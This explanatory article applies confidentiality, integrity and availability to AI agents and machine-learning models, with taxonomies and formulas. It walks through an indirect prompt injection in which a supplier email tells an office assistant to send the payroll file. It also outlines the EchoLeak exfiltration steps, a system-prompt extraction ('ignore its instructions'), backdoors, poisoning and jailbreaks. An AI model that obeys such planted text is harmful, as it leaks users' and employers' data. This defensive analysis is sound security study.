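# Security properties of AI systems: how confidentiality and integrity apply to agents

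## Security properties and how AI agents work

A security property is a condition that a system must keep meeting even when someone attacks it. The three core properties in computer security are confidentiality (information reaches only those authorised to have it), integrity (nobody changes data, instructions or behaviour without authority) and availability (authorised users can use the system when they need it). Engineers developed these for computers that stored files and ran fixed programs. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads information, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a mail program. People now connect agents to their inboxes, their files and their employers' systems, so the three properties must hold for agents too. Their requirements are harder to define for agents, because each property depends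 on who has the authority to do what, and an agent reads text from people with very different rights.

### The three classical properties

U.S. law defines confidentiality, integrity and availability in *Public Printing and Documents*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the federal law on information security. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including protections for personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity (the information really comes from its apparent source) and nonrepudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent it). Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

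The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, uses nearly the same wording in its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* and also defines the loss of each property. A loss of confidentiality is an unauthorised disclosure. A loss of availability, as quoted by the records-research project InterPARES Trust, is a disruption of access to or use of information or a system.

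Confidentiality depends on somebody first deciding who may see what. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authorising as granting a "principal" access to certain information, where a principal is the entity that holds the permissions and is therefore accountable for their use. If everyone in a company may read a file, an employee who reads it does not breach confidentiality, however embarrassing its contents. The statutory definition of integrity covers the improper alteration or destruction of *information* and does not mention behaviour. This was reasonable when a program's behaviour followed from its code, because the code was itself information that could be protected.

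The scheme grew out of efforts to protect government secrets. In *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to today*, Cherdantseva and Hilton (2012) point to two early studies, the Ware Report of 1970 and the Anderson Report of 1972, both about classified information in military or government settings. Some historians find the three goals first presented as a set in the Anderson Report, while others place this in the late 1970s. By 1975, specialists were sorting violations into three kinds: an unauthorised person reads information, changes it, or prevents a rightful user from using it. The name "CIA triad" uses an abbreviation that Steve Lipner coined around 1986. Some organisations add further goals, such as authenticity and accountability.

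Writers in the 1970s already recognized that the "intruder" in these definitions may be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine. Agents have made this problem much worse because an agent has legitimate access to nearly everything it uses.

### Property, attack, harm and control

Taxonomies of AI security often list properties, attacks, harms and controls together, although they are different kinds of thing. A payroll file on a company server illustrates the differences. A *property* is a condition that must hold, such as that only the finance department can read the salaries. An *attack* is a way of breaking that property, such as an outsider tricking a clerk into typing her password on a fake login page. The *harm* is what follows, such as colleagues learning each other's pay and criminals learning whose bank account to target. A *control* protects the property, such as the server requiring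 a code from the clerk's phone as well as her password.

The security property, the attack, the defense and the harm can each vary independently. An outsider who bribes the clerk instead of tricking her violates the same property through a different attack, and the phone code doesn't stop him. If he copies the file but loses his laptop before using or sharing it, he has violated confidentiality without harming anyone. Harm can also occur without a violation, as when the finance director, who is authorized to publish the salaries, does so and half the staff resign.

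The statute keeps these distinctions fairly well. The U.S. Code defines information security as protection from six unauthorised acts (access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, destruction) "in order to provide" the three properties, which separates the acts from the properties. An "incident" need not involve any harm, since an event that "imminently jeopardizes" one of the properties without lawful authority already counts. NIST then ties properties to harms. Its standard grades a system by how bad a breach would be, and rates the impact as low if the breach could be expected to have a limited adverse effect on an organisation's operations or assets, or on individuals. In a bulletin explaining the standard, NIST (2004) makes the grade, which reflects the greatest impact a breach could have, the starting point for choosing controls. This reasoning goes from property to harm to control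 without considering any particular attack, so an agency can decide that its payroll needs strong protection without first identifying how someone might steal it.

Work on agents is less consistent here. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates the attacker's methods from the resulting risks, but its list of risks includes both a way in ("heterogeneous untrusted interfaces") and a way for the agent to fail ("wrong instruction following"). *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. Based on a review of 66 studies, it describes each threat with four entries: the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the compromise enters or spreads, the security property violated, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tried it. Each entry can hold several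 labels, which seems right because a single email to an agent can violate more than one property.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. Ordinary software surrounds the model. Kim and colleagues divide an agent into the model, a memory, the tools and the outside environment. They split the tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something.

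An office assistant of this kind might work for an employee in a finance department. It can read her email, open the payroll file, keep notes in a memory and send email from her account. She asks it to summarise the morning's email from suppliers.

1. **User request.** The employee types her request in plain language. She does not specify which messages to open or in what order.
2. **Context.** The software assembles all the text that the model will read before producing its next output: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the request.
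3. **Model output.** The model produces more text. This may be a reply to the employee, or it may be a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its details, here "search the inbox for messages from suppliers since 8 a.m."
4. **Tool call.** The software recognises the passage as a call and runs it with the employee's permissions. Up to this point there was only text. Now something happens on the mail server.
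5. **Result.** The tool returns the messages it found, and the software adds them to the context. The model then produces its next output from the enlarged context, so steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model writes a final answer.
6. **Memory.** The agent may store something for later, for instance that the employee prefers short summaries. The software can put that note into the context next week, in a session that otherwise has nothing to do with this one.

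In more elaborate agents one model plans the steps and another carries them out, but the cycle is much the same.

An agent's loop allows one mistake to lead to others. Baek and colleagues observe that when a model only answers questions, many failures end at the generated text unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, the generated text is parsed and carried out as an action. A bad input can distort a decision that alters a file or memory note, and the agent can later read the altered version and make another bad decision.

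How exposed an agent is to attack depends on its design. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, each running from least to most flexible, and argue that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The office assistant would rate near the flexible end on most of these dimensions. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send it text. The model chooses the steps, the tools can change things as well as look them up, and the memory lasts beyond the session. Only the set of tools is fixed, which limits the risk somewhat, but it includes a tool for sending mail.

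### Instructions and data in one stream

One of the morning's emails is from a supplier. It contains an ordinary paragraph about an invoice, followed by a sentence telling any AI assistant handling the message to send the current payroll file to the supplier's address. The employee may never see this sentence, since she asked for a summary to avoid reading the mail.

The email is an attempt at indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent reads as data makes it act on the attacker's instructions. Kim and colleagues classify this attacker as an external adversary. The attacker has no access to the agent and leaves instructions in a web page, document or message that it will read. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's own input. In a third method, the attacker plants false data, such as a wrong bank account number on an invoice, instead of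 instructions. The agent then uses the data as if it were correct while doing exactly what the user asked.

The attack can work because a language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it then continues. Once the agent has fetched the email, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's sentence, one after another. Developers use special markers to show where the user's turn begins or where a tool's result ends, though the model processes these markers as input too. Training makes the model likely to follow the text after one marker and to treat the text after another as material to work on, but nothing outside the model stops it from following instructions in that material.

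Processors handle a similar problem differently. Christodorescu and colleagues cite the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops the processor from running anything in a region of memory as instructions, whatever the bytes are. Such a mechanism belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that an attacker cannot influence and that every other security guarantee depends on. In an agent, that base includes the model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source (the "instruction hierarchy" is one such method), but Christodorescu and colleagues judge that this gives at best a probabilistic barrier.

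How much that matters depends on how many times the attacker tries. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and note that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Independence is a crude assumption, and it probably understates the attacker's chances, because a real attacker rewrites the message after each failure.

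An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's own request would lose much of its usefulness. It could not use a tool, for example, without being influenced by the tool's documentation, which comes from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues also give the case of an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. Something it read changed its task, and the change helps the user. They distinguish this from an injection by the *provenance* of the text that prompted the change (where it came from) and the *scope* of the change.

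Both tests seem necessary. Judged by provenance alone, the second GitLab summary would fail, since the prompt for it came from a web page. Scope alone does better with the supplier's email, because a request to summarise mail plainly doesn't cover sending salaries to outsiders. But scope depends on what the user wanted, and users leave much unsaid. If the employee had written "deal with the supplier emails", a reply confirming an invoice number would surely fall within the task, but it is less clear whether a reply attaching last year's invoices would.

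The danger is practical. Christodorescu and colleagues analyze 11 real attacks on agent systems, including some in which attackers extracted data through Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. Kim and colleagues mention attackers who used prompt injection to reach private code repositories.

### The same tool call, twice

Suppose now that the company has hired this supplier to run its payroll, and the employee has the authority to share the file for that purpose. On Monday she tells the assistant to send the supplier the payroll file. The model produces a call to the mail tool with the supplier's address as the recipient and the file as the attachment. The software runs the call, and nothing has gone wrong.

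In the earlier case, the company has made no such arrangement and the employee wants only a summary. The assistant reads the supplier's email, and the model produces a call to the mail tool with the same recipient and attachment as before. The two calls can be identical to the last character, and the mail server handles them the same way because both arrive with the employee's permissions. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, she is the principal both times. The second call is still a violation, because the supplier had no authority to order it and the employee, who might have had that authority, didn't order it.

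The second call breaks confidentiality because salaries reach someone not authorised to have them. Whether it also breaks integrity depends on the definition. A breach is hard to find under the statutory wording, since the payroll file is intact, the email is exactly as the supplier wrote it, and he was free to send it to the employee. But he changed the assistant's behaviour without authority, so for agents, integrity has to cover instructions and actions as well as stored information. Under this wider definition, integrity can fail even when confidentiality holds. This happens if the assistant obeys the supplier, opens the payroll file and prepares the message, but a mail filter stops the salaries from leaving the company.

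The user's right to order an action also has to come from somewhere, in this case from the employer, and it covers only some actions. If company rules forbade the employee to send payroll data outside the company, her own order on Monday would have led to a breach of confidentiality, even with no attacker and no injection.

A control that inspects only the finished call therefore cannot separate the two cases. It would also need information about what led to the call, an idea that formal models of information flow make precise. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a related idea, "confinement", as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Confinement would stop the supplier, but it would also stop the employee on Monday, when the task was to release the data.

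A more flexible control fits the permissions to each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one GitLab issue. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but it may not access anything else on the site or in the user's browser session. Similarly, an assistant summarising supplier mail may read the inbox but not open the payroll file or send anything. Even if the supplier's sentence completely swayed the model, the only effect would be a strange summary.

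Half an hour later, the employee asks the assistant to email the payroll total to the finance director. The assistant now needs both of the permissions it was denied during the first task, but the supplier's sentence is still in its context. Software could clear the context before granting them, which Christodorescu and colleagues consider secure, but the assistant would lose everything else it had learned that morning.

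## Confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine-learning models

Researchers defined confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine-learning models long before anyone connected a language model to an email inbox. Most of these early models were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. These definitions still shape the taxonomies that people now apply to agents.

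### From spam filters to a general scheme

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended a taxonomy they had first published in 2006. A classifier in a security system is meant to keep malicious events from interfering with the system, and they split this purpose into two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from disrupting normal operation. A false negative (hostile input classified as harmless) breaks integrity, as when a spam filter lets spam into the inbox. A false positive breaks availability, as when the filter blocks mail that the user wanted.

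They also separated "causative" attacks, which influence the training data, from "exploratory" ones, which exploit mistakes the classifier already makes. Either kind can target one particular input or a broad class of inputs. Combined with the distinction between integrity and availability, this gives eight classes of attack. In one of their examples, a causative attack on integrity, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only individual words can't distinguish the two, so after retraining on the harmless message it is more likely to let the spam through.

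The scheme had no category for confidentiality. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy violations, in which an attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. They also widened the definition of availability attacks to include any attack that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable.

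The security property an attacker breaks may not be the one they care about. In one attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, researchers sent it messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After retraining, the filter associated those words with spam and blocked legitimate mail, so availability failed. But a spammer using this attack may only want the user to get frustrated and switch the filter off, which would let all the spammer's advertisements through.

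Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) generalised the scheme beyond filters in *SoK*. They defined integrity by the model's outputs, so an attack breaks it by inducing an output or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Confidentiality concerned the model and its training data. They added privacy as a fourth property, with medical patients' data as the main example, but soon afterwards named only three risks, with privacy covering confidentiality as well. They called availability "ill defined" for a model in isolation. This makes sense, since a model on its own is a mathematical function, and only the system running it can be slow or offline.

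Papernot and colleagues counted false positives in face recognition as integrity failures, because they let impostors in. Barreno and colleagues had assigned false positives to availability. The two don't really conflict, because "positive" means "malicious" in a spam filter and "recognised" in a face scanner. Which property has failed therefore depends on what the surrounding system does with the output, not on the type of error.

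### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the current NIST taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2 E2025. It treats predictive models, such as classifiers, separately from generative models, such as language models. The authors sort attacks by the attacker's goal, among other things, and recognise four goals:

- An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's outputs or functions.
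- An *integrity violation* forces the system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective.
- A *privacy compromise* gives the attacker restricted or proprietary information. This covers the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its architecture, and for generative systems also sensitive material the model can access, such as a company's documents.
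- *Misuse enablement*, which applies only to generative systems, circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The report's index assigns attacks to these categories as follows.

| Category | Predictive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection |
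| Integrity | Evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoors, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoors, direct and indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoors, membership inference, training-data attacks, extraction of data and prompts, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
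| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. An energy-latency attack sends inputs that make the model run slowly and use more energy. Property inference reveals a property of the whole training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

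The index is not entirely reliable. In June 2025, NIST announced on its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report that the page listing the predictive attacks contains an error, although the entries above agree with the body of the report. The generative list omits model extraction, which the text counts as a privacy compromise. The index also has a fifth heading, supply-chain attacks, which describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker compromises.

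Prompt injection appears in all four rows for generative AI, which seems correct because an injected instruction can make a model run a pointless loop before answering (availability), summarise a document falsely (integrity) or forward private email (privacy). A defender who knows only that an attack uses prompt injection can therefore infer little about which property is at risk.

The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which is numbered 2023, had no separate section on agents. It listed "abuse violations" under indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition makes misuse a separate goal, and its index links misuse to direct injection instead. The earlier section on supply chains included a flaw in how software loads saved files. The 2025 edition omits this flaw and covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

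The new section on agents has only two paragraphs. Vassilev and colleagues reason that agents inherit the weaknesses of their generative models, and that tools increase the potential harm because an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run arbitrary code or steal data from its environment. In March 2025 they judged research on agent security to be at an early stage. They created no new category for agents and placed manipulated tool calls under integrity. Their taxonomy has no entry for an agent's memory, which attackers can also poison. If the office assistant sends the payroll file to the supplier, the taxonomy has terms for the hijacking and the leak, but no separate term for an action that nobody with authority ordered.

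### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes its input. The attacker looks for a small change *r* to an input *x* that makes the model *h* give a wrong label *l* of his choice, so that *h*(*x* + *r*) = *l*. A quick way to produce some wrong label, though not necessarily a chosen one, is the fast gradient sign method:

*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

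Here *J* measures the model's error on input *x* with true label *y*, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ε sets the size of the change. For an image, the gradient shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. Papernot and colleagues cite a test on handwritten digits in which a model with nearly the best performance at the time misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way.

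Real attackers may not need calculus to evade a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Evasion puts the model's decision and whatever depends on it at risk, and it breaks integrity in the sense of controlled outputs.

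Poisoning happens during training and threatens both the training data and the model that learns from it. Papernot and colleagues report a theoretical limit on how much tampering any learning algorithm can tolerate. For an algorithm to keep its error rate down to *q*, the fraction β of training examples that the attacker can modify must satisfy β ≤ *q*/(1 + *q*). A classifier that has to be 90% accurate (*q* = 0.1) can therefore tolerate tampering with at most about 9% of its training data.

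In the NIST scheme, the property that poisoning breaks depends on how widely the errors spread. If the model gets worse at everything, the attack is on availability. If it fails only on a few inputs that the attacker selected, the attack is on integrity. Under the classical definition, both attacks breach integrity if the attacker altered the training data without permission. Sometimes, though, he has permission. Large training sets often consist of lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content of what are then his own websites.

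A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. In an early demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a chosen class. The classifier then learned to assign any image containing the patch to that class. This attack breaches the model's integrity, but the definitions differ on when the breach occurs. If integrity concerns outputs, the breach occurs when someone shows the model the patch, whereas if it concerns the stored model, the breach occurs during training. The second definition is more useful to a company buying a model, because the company could test it on ordinary images for months without detecting the backdoor.

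In generative models, the hidden trigger can be a word or phrase. It may act as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with any request the developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further safety training.

### Membership inference and model extraction

A membership inference attack breaks the confidentiality of training data by inferring whether a particular record was in it. The asset at risk is a fact about a person. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple and widely used version in which the attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's loss on it, a measure of error, falls below a threshold, typically the average loss on training examples. Training reduces the loss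 on the examples a model learns from, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was one of them.

The main defence is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. A training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

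(This ε is unrelated to the one in the evasion formula.) When ε is close to zero, the result is almost equally likely with or without the record, so it gives the attacker almost no evidence. In practice ε is often large. Vassilev and colleagues mention that the 2020 U.S. Census release used 19.61, which lets the probabilities differ by a factor of roughly 330 million and on its own guarantees very little. This is the worst case, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the leakage, for instance by planting recognisable fake records in the training data and trying to detect them in the model's output.

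Model extraction targets the model itself, and for a simple model it requires only school algebra. Logistic regression computes a probability *p* from inputs *x* using log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are secret. If the service reports exact probabilities, each query gives the attacker one linear equation in *w* and *b*. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so eleven well-chosen queries reveal all of them.

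Larger models are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible, presumably meaning in general, since algebra can recover simple models. Attackers usually settle for a substitute that performs about as well. Partial theft is still possible, and researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models, up to mathematical symmetries, by querying them. Extraction breaks confidentiality, and the asset at risk is the owner's investment. It may also be a first step toward evasion, because an attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradients that evasion requires.

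### When a wrong output counts as a breach of integrity

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign and a car reads it as a speed limit. The statutory definition of integrity covers only information, and the attacker hasn't modified any information the carmaker holds. The weights are intact, the camera recorded the sign accurately, stickers included, and the classifier computed the function its developers trained. Barreno and colleagues didn't face this problem because their integrity goal protected the system behind the filter, and the spam did get into that system. The problem arose when later authors applied integrity to the model's output instead.

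If an attacker broke into a car's network and changed "stop" to "speed limit" on its way from the classifier to the brakes, everyone would call that a violation of integrity. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign to make the classifier misread it gets the same false message to the brakes, so it would be strange not to call that a violation of integrity too.

The wider definition is harder to check, though. An engineer can compare a stored file with a trusted copy, but to find a corrupted output she must know what the output should have been. That is harder for an email summary, which could be written in many acceptable ways, than for the classification of a stop sign, which has one right answer. The NIST wording, "intended objectives", also does not specify whose intentions count when the developer, the employer and the user want different things.

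A wrong answer isn't enough for a violation either, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary. Ivy growing over the sign might cause the same misreading as the stickers, but it wouldn't count as a violation. Identifying a violation therefore requires knowing what caused the output, which can't be determined from the output alone, as with the office assistant's two identical tool calls.

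Defining integrity by outputs also blurs its boundary with availability. Papernot and colleagues describe images that force a self-driving car to stop abruptly on a motorway and block traffic. They treat this as denial of service, although the attacker achieves it by choosing the model's output. It seems best to record the attack as a violation of both properties, because it corrupts the car's decision and makes the road unavailable.

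### Privacy and stolen weights

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common word in traditional security, but they use "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to use it for the exposure of both secrets about the model and its training data. *Odyssey* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, instead lists "confidentiality" with integrity and availability as the consequences specific to machine learning.

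The broader use of "privacy" fits model weights poorly. If the weights of a model trained on weather records leak, the company loses a valuable secret, but nobody's privacy is violated. The paper uses "privacy violation" to mean a confidentiality breach. A footnote defines the term as a loss of confidential information about the model, which may or may not lead to privacy violations for individuals.

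Calling model extraction a privacy attack can mislead people about defences. Differential privacy protects against membership inference but, according to the same report, gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. A manager who reads that her model has strong privacy protection, and that model extraction is a privacy attack, could reasonably conclude that her weights are safe.

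The taxonomy also treats theft of a model's weights differently depending on the method. It lists reconstructing the weights through queries as model extraction. Breaking into the server and copying the file gives the thief a better copy, but the taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity, even though the owner loses the same secret either way. An organisation that used only this taxonomy to plan the protection of its weights would overlook server break-ins, the simplest way to steal them.

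Confidentiality covers membership inference attacks only if the rule about who may know a fact extends to what people can infer from permitted outputs. Suppose a hospital publishes a model for anyone to use. A stranger can run a membership inference attack using only permitted queries, without opening a patient's file. The NIST definition for predictive models covers this attack because it refers to "unintended leakage". The definition for generative models refers to "unauthorized access", which fits less well. With the extended rule, confidentiality is a better name for the property than privacy, which can keep its ordinary meaning of the interest that patients have in that property.

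### Misuse as a fourth category

Unlike the other categories, misuse enablement has no obvious security property that it violates. When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the service stays available, and the answer may contain no secrets. The user has bypassed a restriction, which is a control in the terms used for the payroll file. Bypassing a control matters because of the property it protects, and the definition of misuse doesn't specify one.

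By the report's own definitions, the missing property could be integrity. The owner intended the chatbot to refuse, so it misperforms against its intended objectives when it gives the attacker the answer they wanted. Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking among integrity attacks when a third party plants the text. The same forbidden answer can therefore count as misuse if the user provokes it and as an integrity violation if an outsider does. For an agent, the corresponding question is whether a jailbreak takes it outside its authorised task.

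The paper uses a separate category because the techniques for getting past restrictions are often the same whatever the user wants to do afterwards, so researchers can classify them without listing every possible abuse. The victims also differ from those of most integrity attacks, which harm the system's owner or its users. Here the user is the attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the system.

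Open models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a stronger reason. A person can train away such a model's refusals on his own computer, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. Licence terms aside, he has changed only his own copy, so it would be a stretch to say he violated the integrity of anyone's system, even though the result may be dangerous.

If misuse is defined by restrictions, however, a user who gets a model to write a phishing email has violated nothing unless the developer tried to prevent it. A developer could therefore eliminate misuse enablement, as defined, by removing every safeguard. The category covers only whether safeguards hold, so a developer who wants to know how much harm people can do with a model has to assess that separately.

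## Confidentiality in systems that can act

Confidentiality for a classifier mainly means protecting its parameters and training data. For an agent, it also means protecting the information the agent collects as it works, which its tools can send out of the system. Confidentiality therefore depends on both who may open a file and where its contents go after the agent opens it.

### What an agent has to keep secret

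Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, and Kim and colleagues list mostly the same secrets. Each secret has different likely attackers and can leak in different ways.

- *Weights.* Besides competitors who attempt model extraction, the company that hosts the model is a danger. According to Forough and colleagues, a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) can read the weights unencrypted, whatever protections the application has.
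- *System prompt.* This is the developer's standing instructions, which may contain trade secrets, and here the likely thief is a user. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a customer who tells a support agent to ignore its instructions and explain a pricing algorithm that they forbid it to reveal.
- *User data in the context.* Emails and documents have to stay away from outsiders, and often from colleagues too. They leak through replies and tool calls. In ordinary software, programming languages and access controls regulate where data can go, but Kim and colleagues point out that in an agent, data can flow from any input to any output.
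- *Memory.* One user's stored notes have to stay hidden from the agent's other users. They leak when the software puts an old note into somebody else's session, or when an attacker gets into the memory store.
- *Credentials.* These are passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services. Almost nobody should see them, sometimes not even the user. An agent that finds a key in test code may copy it into a program that others can read, and a thief with the key no longer needs the agent.
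- *Cached computation.* While a model writes, the software keeps intermediate results for the text so far in what engineers call the KV cache, which saves recomputing them. The cache derives from the context, so it can be just as sensitive. Whoever controls the machine may be able to read it, and someone sharing the hardware might infer something from timing.

There is little evidence that agents leak information through timing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the timing of tool calls or patterns in network traffic could reveal information, but after reviewing work up to October 2025 they knew of no study of such attacks on agentic systems.

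The same person can own one secret and be the attacker for another. The finance employee owns much of the mail in her assistant's context, but the assistant's developer may want to hide the system prompt from her. "Keep the context secret" is therefore incomplete as a policy, because the context holds several people's secrets.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, an exploit named EchoLeak showed that a single email could make Microsoft Copilot leak private data. It has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. Kim and colleagues outline how it worked:

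1. The attacker sends an email containing a malicious document to someone at a company that uses the assistant.
2. The assistant's retrieval system, which fetches material relevant to the user's work, brings in the attacker's text.
3. Nothing keeps the attacker's text apart from the user's private data, and sensitive data flows into the assistant's output.
4. The data reaches a server that the attacker controls. The user doesn't have to do anything.

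An assistant can carry out the last step, sending the data out, just by writing an answer. Kim and colleagues describe a general way this can happen. The answer contains a web address with private data in it, and the program displaying the answer fetches that address automatically, perhaps to show a preview. The request delivers the data to whoever runs the server. A security team that checked only the assistant's mail tool would miss this.

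Forough and colleagues list EchoLeak among incidents that make such threats "operational rather than hypothetical". However, they describe a demonstration that the attack works on a deployed product, not a theft from a particular company.

An assistant in this position already has permission to read the user's mail and files, so it doesn't need to break into anything. A file server checks permissions when someone opens a file, and the assistant passes this check. The breach occurs later, when the contents go to someone who has no right to them.

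Human employees create the same gap. Anyone in the finance department is allowed to read the salaries and could then email them to a friend. The company relies mostly on employees' judgment and fear of dismissal to prevent this. With an agent, the company relies on a model that can take instructions from the friend.

### Data isolation

Siu and colleagues propose a rule that applies when data leaves. They call it data isolation, and it is one of four security properties in their framework (the others concern instructions, objectives and actions). Suppose the agent makes a tool call with content *x*. Let *L*(*x*) be the set of sources that *x* came from, *D* the set of destinations it will reach, and *R* the set of permitted pairs. The call satisfies data isolation if

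for every *s* in *L*(*x*) and every *d* in *D*, (*s*, *d*) ∈ *R*.

The call is a violation unless every source of the data has permission to send to every destination.

In both of the assistant's two identical calls, *L*(*x*) contains the payroll file and *D* contains the supplier. On Monday the supplier has a contract to run the payroll, so the pair (payroll file, supplier) is in *R* and the call passes. Without that contract, the pair is missing from *R* and the call fails.

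The rule also applies to messages that combine several sources and go to several recipients. Suppose there is no payroll contract and the employee asks for one message, addressed to both the finance director and the supplier, that gives the payroll total and an invoice number. With two sources and two destinations, there are four pairs to check. Three are allowed, but the fourth would send payroll data to the supplier, so the whole message breaks the rule. The assistant would have to write two messages instead.

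The rule can still hold when nobody with authority ordered the transfer. Suppose the supplier does run the payroll, but today the employee has asked only for a summary of her mail. The supplier's email contains an instruction to send the file, and the assistant follows it. The pair is in *R*, so data isolation holds. Perhaps that is the right result for a rule about confidentiality, since the salaries have gone to a firm that is entitled to have them. If so, the failure is one of authority, which the other three properties cover.

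Leaks between sessions illustrate the rule better. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant stores User A's grocery budget and later mentions it while helping User B. The source is A, the destination is B, and *R* has no pair that lets A's budget go to B. Neither user carried out an attack. A later position paper (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026, in *Position*) gives a more serious example. On Monday, a legal research agent helps one attorney with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, it mentions the witness's name while answering another attorney's question about precedent. Someone looking only at Friday's session would see a helpful answer. Benchmarks that clear the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this kind of leak, because they delete the information that would leak.

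Two details of the rule must be resolved before anyone could implement it. First, in the background section of the *Framework* paper, a pair such as (User A, A's calendar) means that A may *access* the calendar, so information flows from the calendar to A. In the data isolation rule, the first member of the pair *sends* information to the second, which is the opposite direction, so an engineer would need two separate lists of permissions. Second, Siu and colleagues treat *L* as an ideal function and admit that computing it means solving the problem of tracking information through a neural network. For example, if the assistant has read both the payroll file and an invoice, it isn't obvious which of them influenced the phrase "costs are up this month".

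The classification is also inconsistent. An employee without access to the HR database asks an agent that has access to show her all salaries, and the agent complies. Siu and colleagues classify this as a "confused deputy" problem, where a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, and count it as a failure of source authorization. But her request satisfies their formula for source authorization, which checks whether the person giving the instruction is authenticated. The leak violates the data isolation rule instead, because the database has no permission to send salaries to her.

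### Contextual integrity

Data isolation does not determine which pairs belong in *R*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed a version of this question in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Her concern was surveillance in public places, where the usual distinction between public and private information gives little protection. She argued that gathering and passing on information should suit the context and follow its norms. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for a patient to share details of his physical condition but not his salary.

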